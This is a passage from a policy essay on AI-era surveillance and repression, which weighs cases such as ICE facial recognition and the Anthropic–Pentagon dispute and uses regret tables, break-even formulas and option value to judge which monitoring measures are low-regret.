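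These cases weaken the argument that safety measures are to blame for surveillance, because the government did not need a threat from AI or pathogens to justify them. The records had existed for decades, but who could combine them had changed. A new register built for safety would still add another source of records to combine.

### Protesters and the people who oversee officials

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support of Hamas. According to evidence at a later trial, the Department of Homeland Security took analysts off other work to examine about 5,000 names, most of them from a website that lists critics of Israel, and the analysts wrote reports on only 100 to 200 people. In September 2025 the judge ruled that the policy of arresting and deporting people for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.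 An AI system that could write all 5,000 reports would remove the limit set by the shortage of analysts.

The Department of Homeland Security has also tried to find out who runs anonymous accounts that criticise or track ICE. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that the department had sent hundreds of subpoenas to companies including Google, Meta and Reddit. These subpoenas don't need a judge's approval. Officials withdrew several after the account owners went to court, but that protection depends on hearing about the subpoena and being able to find a lawyer.

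Immigration agents on the street use the app Mobile Fortify to compare photographs of people's faces with government records. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. During the large immigration operation in Minneapolis that winter, agents also scanned observers and protesters. One observer, Nicole Cleland, said in a court statement that an agent greeted her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later she lost her membership of a programme that speeds travellers through airports. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but observers who heard about it might well have stayed at home. The Department of Homeland Security denied keeping a database of protesters.

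In March 2025, Hungary tried to deter Pride marches with a law that let police ban them and use facial recognition to identify participants, who could be fined up to about €500. More than 100,000 people still marched in Budapest that June, and the police announced that they would not take action against the participants. A large enough crowd can still defeat this kind of threat. Software could easily produce 100,000 fines, so the marchers were protected mainly by the political backlash that sending them would have caused.

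Surveillance can also weaken the people who are supposed to oversee a government. In 2014 the CIA admitted that its staff had improperly searched computers used by Senate investigators examining its treatment of prisoners. In February 2026 photographs from a congressional hearing showed the attorney general with a record of what Representative Pramila Jayapal had searched for in the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Such logs have a proper security purpose, but a legislator who knows that an agency can see which documents she reads may find it harder to investigate that agency.

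### When the supplier refuses

In July 2025 Anthropic and three of its competitors each signed a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law hadn't kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

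The department said it had no interest in illegal surveillance, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California blocked these measures as likely retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar designation under another law, which kept Anthropic out of defense contracts while that case continued.

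OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the president's order. After criticism, it added wording against the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. A contract offers limited protection, because the two sides may disagree about what counts as surveillance and the company may not see what a classified system is doing.

The dispute shows how AI changes the old check on surveillance, which was that the people needed to carry it out could refuse. One Stasi informer's refusal made no difference, but a government would have struggled if most of them had refused. With AI, a single company's refusal can matter a great deal, though only until a competitor agrees. A company can't refuse at all if the government runs a downloadable model on its own computers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes how OpenAI banned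 accounts from China in February 2025 for using ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring protests abroad. OpenAI believed that the tool itself ran on Meta's downloadable Llama model, so the ban probably inconvenienced its makers without stopping them.

The department also had a point about democracy. Letting a few executives decide what an elected government may do also concentrates power. The same problem arose when Apple and Google blocked an update to England's COVID-19 app. Congress could settle the question by requiring a warrant for data that agencies now buy. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to do this, but the Senate never voted on it.

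### Does surveillance enable repression or accompany it?

Surveillance can also protect distributed power. Banks' reports of suspicious payments led investigators to Eliot Spitzer, the governor of New York, who resigned in 2008. Bystanders' videos of fatal shootings by federal agents in Minneapolis in January 2026 contradicted officials' accounts. The videos are little evidence for state surveillance, though, because citizens recorded them.

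Crime and disasters can concentrate power too. After gangs in El Salvador murdered 62 people on a single day in March 2022, the government declared a state of emergency and has since arrested more than 80,000 people. Murders fell sharply, and President Nayib Bukele became so popular that he won a second consecutive term, even though the constitution appeared to forbid it. In 2025 the legislature abolished term limits. Surveillance that prevented a catastrophic attack might therefore also prevent a crackdown, and a fair assessment should count that as a benefit.

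One more defensive system may also add very little to what a government can already do. Testing a city's sewage gives a secret police force almost nothing, and a list of people who buy synthetic DNA gives it little that it couldn't get from phone and bank records. A list of everyone's verified online accounts would be far more useful because it would identify anonymous critics.

Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, take no position on whether AI is a central cause of the worldwide trend towards authoritarian politics. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including police cameras in the United States and Britain and a policing platform in China's Xinjiang region. They found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, such as police reuse of administrative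 data and human checks that staff didn't carry out properly. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two types of government. The study has no comparison cases without AI, so it can't show how much difference AI made.

Dividing surveillance among many owners does not necessarily distribute power. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems can escape oversight because nobody is clearly responsible for them. The American company Flock, for example, supplies licence-plate cameras to thousands of separate police forces. They can search one another's data, so one officer can use nearly all of the cameras. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

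To show that surveillance enables repression, researchers need differences in surveillance that politics didn't cause, such as those across the Stasi's district borders. They also need a measure of repression or protest that doesn't come from the police or a censored press, such as satellite images of crowds. The most useful evidence might come from switching a surveillance system off. If surveillance accompanies repression without enabling it, a government that loses access to the data should repress people about as much as before.

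Researchers could use the Medicaid case to test this. From August 2025 until January 2026, the order barred ICE from using patients' records from the 20 states that had sued, but not from the others. Researchers could compare how the number of home arrests changed in the two groups of states when the order took effect and when it was partly lifted. They would have to allow for large operations such as the one in Minnesota, which was among the states that sued. If home arrests rose in the protected states only after ICE gained access to the addresses, the data probably made some of those arrests possible. If home arrests changed in the same way in both groups, ICE was probably finding people by other means.

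## How can a planner tell which measures are low-regret?

A planner has to decide whether to build a monitoring system before anyone has settled how much surveillance adds to repression. That uncertainty remains even if someone calls the system "no-regret", because the label depends on which futures they chose to consider. A planner can test the label by writing those futures down.

### One bad column

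In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much worse its outcome is than the best outcome available in the same future. The table below scores three options in three futures, with the regret in brackets. The numbers are illustrative. A score of 0 means a society with sound institutions, no monitoring and no attack, and −100 means a catastrophe.

| Option | Serious threat, sound institutions | No serious threat, sound institutions | Captured institutions | Largest regret |
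|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal identified monitoring | −30 (0) | −5 (5) | −90 (80) | 80 |
| Anonymous or targeted monitoring | −45 (15) | −1 (1) | −15 (5) | 15 |
| No monitoring | −100 (70) | 0 (0) | −10 (0) | 70 |

Universal monitoring is not low-regret once the table includes a column for captured institutions, because there it can be 80 worse than doing nothing, and one bad column is enough to disqualify a measure. Without that column, a planner could fairly call it low-regret, since it is never more than 5 worse than doing nothing and is 70 better if the threat is serious. The four AI futures that Jackson sets out do not include captured institutions.

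Anonymous or targeted monitoring is at most 5 worse than doing nothing, which makes it low-regret but not no-regret. Doing nothing passes the no-regret test because it can't be worse than itself, yet it has a regret of 70 if the threat is real. That is a good reason to compare every option with the best one available rather than with doing nothing. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is anonymous monitoring.

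The result depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose a captured government could do little with universal monitoring that it couldn't already do with phone and bank records. The outcome under that government might then be −20 instead of −90, and universal monitoring would have the smallest maximum regret, at 10. Or suppose anonymous monitoring barely worked, and the outcome was −95 when the threat was serious. Its maximum regret would then be 65, only slightly less than that of doing nothing.

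### How likely is each future?

The table gives an unlikely future the same weight as a likely one. To add probabilities, suppose that a catastrophe has an annual chance p and would cause a loss L, and that a measure removes a share r of that risk. On average the measure saves p × r × L a year. Suppose also that the institutions running it have an annual chance h of falling into the wrong hands, and that the measure would then do added harm D. Before running costs, it breaks even when

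p × r × L = h × D

If p is 0.2%, r is 10%, L is 100 and D is 10, the measure saves 0.02 a year and breaks even when h is 0.2%. If h is 0.5%, the expected harm is 2.5 times the benefit.

An annual chance of 0.5% compounds to about 14% over 30 years, since 1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14. A 0.2% annual chance of catastrophe likewise becomes about 6% over the same period, so comparing the annual figure for one risk with the 30-year figure for the other is misleading.

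| Change from the example | Break-even annual chance of capture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Catastrophe is five times as likely (p = 1%) | 1% |
| Measure removes only 1% of the risk | 0.02% |
| Captured system does five times the harm (D = 50) | 0.04% |
| Captured system does very little harm (D = 0.1) | 20% |

A measure that would give a captured government almost nothing is therefore worth having even in a very unstable country. Lock-in lowers the break-even chance, because D covers all the harm done until somebody removes the system. If a captured system lasts twice as long, D roughly doubles and the break-even chance halves.

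The formula also assumes that the measure doesn't make capture more likely. If the measure raised the annual probability of capture by just 0.01 percentage points, and capture did a total harm of 50 to society, the extra expected harm would be 0.005 a year, a quarter of the benefit in the original example.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, used the same product of probability, loss and risk reduction to examine American spending after 11 September 2001. They put the increase at $75 billion a year and assumed, generously in their view, that it had removed 45% of the risk. The spending would then be worth its cost only if, without it, there would be about 1,667 successful attacks a year, each doing $100 million of damage. For a nuclear explosion costing $5 trillion, one attack in 30 years would be enough. By the same arithmetic,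 a pandemic costing $50 trillion would justify the spending if one were expected every 300 years. Defenses against catastrophes can therefore pass this test even though defenses against ordinary terrorism fail it badly, which strengthens the case for guarding against AI-assisted pathogens. However, the calculation counts only government spending, so any harm to civil liberties would have to be added.

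They also credited older security measures and public alertness after the attacks with removing half of the original risk. Passengers and crew stopped the shoe bomber in 2001 and the underwear bomber in 2009, and a street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square in 2010. A new system should get credit only for the risk it removes beyond what these cheaper protections already remove. If these protections have already halved the risk, p is half as large, and so is the break-even chance of capture.

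Estimating p is hard but sometimes possible. Mueller and Stewart note that in 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541, which implies an annual chance of attack below one in 30,000. An insurer would have far less evidence for estimating the chance of an attack with an engineered pathogen. A break-even calculation doesn't require exact values for h or p, only a judgment about whether the real figure is above or below the threshold. *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (Sunstein 2016) recommends the method for national security partly for this reason.

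The formula's main weakness is that it requires L and D to be in the same units. Lives and political freedom are different kinds of thing, and many people would refuse to trade one for the other at any fixed rate. Sunstein accepts that goods that can't be measured on one scale cause difficulties, and suggests prohibiting some uses of surveillance, such as punishing free speech, regardless of the calculation.

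### Why a permanent measure must clear a higher bar

Some choices close off later ones. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, worked out what this means for decisions under uncertainty. In the standard example, the owner of a tract of wild land can develop it now or wait. Nobody can restore the land once it is developed, but an owner who waits will learn how valuable each use is.

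Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. B₁ is the benefit now and B₂ the benefit later, 1 means developed and 0 means preserved, and E is the average over everything the owner might learn:

- Value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]
- Value of waiting = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

The "max" appears only under waiting because only an owner who has waited can still choose the better use. An analyst who uses average future benefits from the start would instead take the larger of E[B₂(0)] and E[B₂(1)]. That figure is never higher than the true one, and the difference is the option value.

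Suppose a government is considering a permanent register of everyone who buys certain laboratory equipment. In its first few years the register is worth 1. After that, it is equally likely to be worth 10, because the threat proves serious, or −8, because the threat fades and officials misuse the names. The average later value is 1, so building now is worth 2 in total, which would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is worth more, because the government can then build the register only if the threat proves serious, which is worth half of 10, or 5. The option value of waiting is 5 − 1 = 4, so the register has to be worth at least 4 in its first few years to justify building it immediately.

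If the government could close the register and destroy the names when the threat faded, building now would be worth 1 + 5 = 6, more than waiting is worth. A reliable way to shut the register down therefore adds 4, twice the value of a permanent register.

A surveillance system can be hard to shut down for political reasons, even when nothing physical prevents it. The economist Charles Sims counts political inflexibility as a source of irreversibility, and the record of surveillance systems outlasting their purpose suggests that planners should treat many of them as at least partly permanent.

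As Fisher stresses, waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something from it. Five years of waiting would reveal very little about how often a once-in-a-century attack occurs, but waiting could be useful for finding out whether DNA screening works or how far AI really helps an amateur. If a programme is secret, the public can't learn from running it either. Economists have also found exceptions to the general result, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than they had recognised.

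### A catastrophe can't be undone either

Supporters of surveillance can use the same argument for their side. If permanent damage justifies caution, and deaths in a pandemic are permanent, a government should build its defenses early. *The Precautionary Principle* (2010), an essay in a Cato Unbound debate about the surveillance state, asks why people who demand precaution about environmental dangers shouldn't demand it about terrorism. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) calls the corresponding approach to climate change "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

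This objection is correct, so irreversibility alone can't decide the matter. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows that environmental policy has the same problem. Money sunk into a policy is a reason to wait for more information, while permanent damage is a reason to act sooner, so when to act depends on which is larger and how uncertain each is. In the register example, a 4% chance of preventing a loss of 100 during the first few years would be worth 4, enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. Most single measures would have a much lower chance than that, but 4% is conceivable for a very good one in a dangerous decade.

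A catastrophe might also destroy the institutions that surveillance threatens. In the story Bostrom tells about easily made nuclear bombs, even the optimistic ending has paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. The break-even formula can include this. Let k be the chance that a catastrophe leads to capture, and H the harm a captured government would do even without the measure. Preventing a catastrophe now saves L + k × H. But when the measure fails to prevent one, the frightened government inherits it and can use it to do the added harm D. The measure breaks even when

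p × r × (L + k × H) = h × D + p × (1 − r) × k × D

where h is now the chance of capture in a year without a catastrophe. If k is 30%, H is 50 and the other figures stay as they were, the break-even value of h falls slightly, from 0.2% to about 0.18%. So allowing for a crackdown makes the measure look worse. The reason is that it removes only 10% of the risk, so nine catastrophes in ten still happen, and each may hand a working surveillance system to a government that has stopped observing limits. If the measure removed half of the risk, the break-even value would rise, from 1% to about 1.1%.

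The effect changes direction when r equals D ÷ (D + H), which is about 17% with these numbers, regardless of how likely a crackdown is. A planner can therefore credit surveillance with protecting freedom after a disaster only if it is good enough at preventing the disaster, because a weak system makes the aftermath worse.

### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

People who disagree about AI may put p anywhere from nearly zero to several per cent a year, and no analysis will get them to agree before a vote. Robust decision making, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, does not require agreement. As Lempert (2025) describes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, analysts test each proposed plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, and revise it to cope with them. An early study compared carbon taxes with subsidies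 for clean technology in 1,611 simulated futures and found that a combination of the two performed well.

A planner can do a very small version of this analysis with the break-even formula, keeping L at 100 and trying three values for each disputed quantity. With 0.1%, 0.2% and 1% for p, 1%, 10% and 50% for r, and 0.05%, 0.3% and 1.5% for h, there are 27 possible futures. An identified system with a D of 10 is worth having in 12 of them. An anonymous system with a D of 0.1 is worth having in 26 if it is equally effective, and in 21 even if it removes only a tenth as much risk.

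Whether the identified system passes depends more on how much of the risk it removes than on p, partly because the range for p is narrower. It passes in seven of the nine futures when it removes half of the risk, but in only one when it removes 1%. Still, this suggests that people arguing about a surveillance system may spend too long on how likely an attack is and too little on whether the system would stop it.

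The method also favours plans that change as evidence arrives. Planners choose "signposts" in advance and decide what to do when one appears. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that AI regulators be able to act early, scale up their measures, and respond quickly to changing conditions. For surveillance, the signposts need to cover the institutions as well as the threat. For example, a law could suspend searches of a database whenever its oversight board lacks a quorum. Such a law would have suspended searches in the United States in January 2025.

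Climate researchers use the word maladaptation for protective measures that leave people worse off. In 2010 the geographers Jon Barnett and Saffron O'Neill used Melbourne's plans for a desalination plant and a water pipeline as an example. The projects would use a lot of energy, raise poorer households' water bills, and weaken the incentive to save water. They would also commit the city to one expensive approach for decades. Most of these faults have close equivalents in surveillance. Monitoring can fall hardest on people who already have reason to fear the authorities, or use up money that could have gone to better defenses, as BioWatch did. It can also make other precautions seem unnecessary. A planner who considers only whether a measure makes an attack less likely will miss these harms.

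### Five questions about a particular system

Most planners will never have reliable values for h and D, but they can find out how a system works. These questions cover the features that matter most:

1. Does it record persons or things? A list of names is much more useful to a captured government than a list of viruses, so this has the largest effect on D.
2. Can somebody change the target list secretly? If so, D should include everything the system could search for, and not just what it searches for today.
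3. Can one party operate it alone? The more independent bodies have to agree, the more of them a would-be abuser has to control, which lowers h.
4. Can its operators switch it off and destroy the data? If they can, the government loses much less by acting early.
5. Does a measure without surveillance give similar protection? If it does, the monitoring adds little to r and its harms buy almost nothing. Sunstein similarly advises against gratuitous costs.

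The table applies them to one measure from each of the four families.

| Measure | Persons or things? | Secret changes? | One party alone? | Off and erased? | Substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing a large city's sewage | Things, if laboratories delete human DNA | Possible, by testing stored samples | Usually | Yes, if laboratories destroy samples | Partial: clean air, vaccines |
| Intrusion sensors on a hospital's own network | Both | Yes, by the hospital | Yes, for one hospital | Yes | Partial: backups, rapid repair |
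| Name checks for restricted AI hacking tools | Persons, but only applicants | Partly | Largely, the AI company | Yes, if every contractor deletes its copies | Partial: faster software repairs |
| Classifiers scanning everyone's messages on their phones | Persons | Yes | Often | Difficult | Partial: searches of suspects |

Sewage sequencing is the lowest-regret of these measures, but only under conditions that current American practice doesn't guarantee. It becomes much less clearly low-regret if the laboratory keeps its samples indefinitely or the sewer serves a single dormitory. Clean air would slow an outbreak but wouldn't reveal it, so it complements sewage monitoring rather than replacing it.

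The hospital's sensors show why no single answer should settle a case. They record people, and the hospital can run them alone and change what they look for. But the hospital already controls its own network, so misusing a sensor would add little to its power over anyone else. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues list better intrusion detection alongside spare capacity and rapid repair plans, and a sensible hospital would want all three. The sensors are low-regret as long as each organisation keeps its users' traffic data to itself. Sending all of that data to a government database would make them a different measure with a much larger D.

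Identity checks for hacking tools are low-regret while they stay narrow. A captured government would get a list of security professionals, which would be bad for them but wouldn't help it much against the general public. Extending the checks to everyone who uses a chatbot would multiply the harm and do little more to stop a capable attacker. Even narrow checks will become less useful as downloadable models catch up, so they should have an end date, or at least a date by which the company has to show that they still block attackers from something unavailable elsewhere.

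Scanning everyone's messages does badly on nearly every question. It does best on the last one, because searches limited to suspects would miss offenders whom nobody suspects. Someone could still argue that the crimes it would uncover are terrible enough to justify the danger, but they would need good evidence of how many more people the scanning would protect. They couldn't claim that society would lose little if the wrong people gained control of the system.
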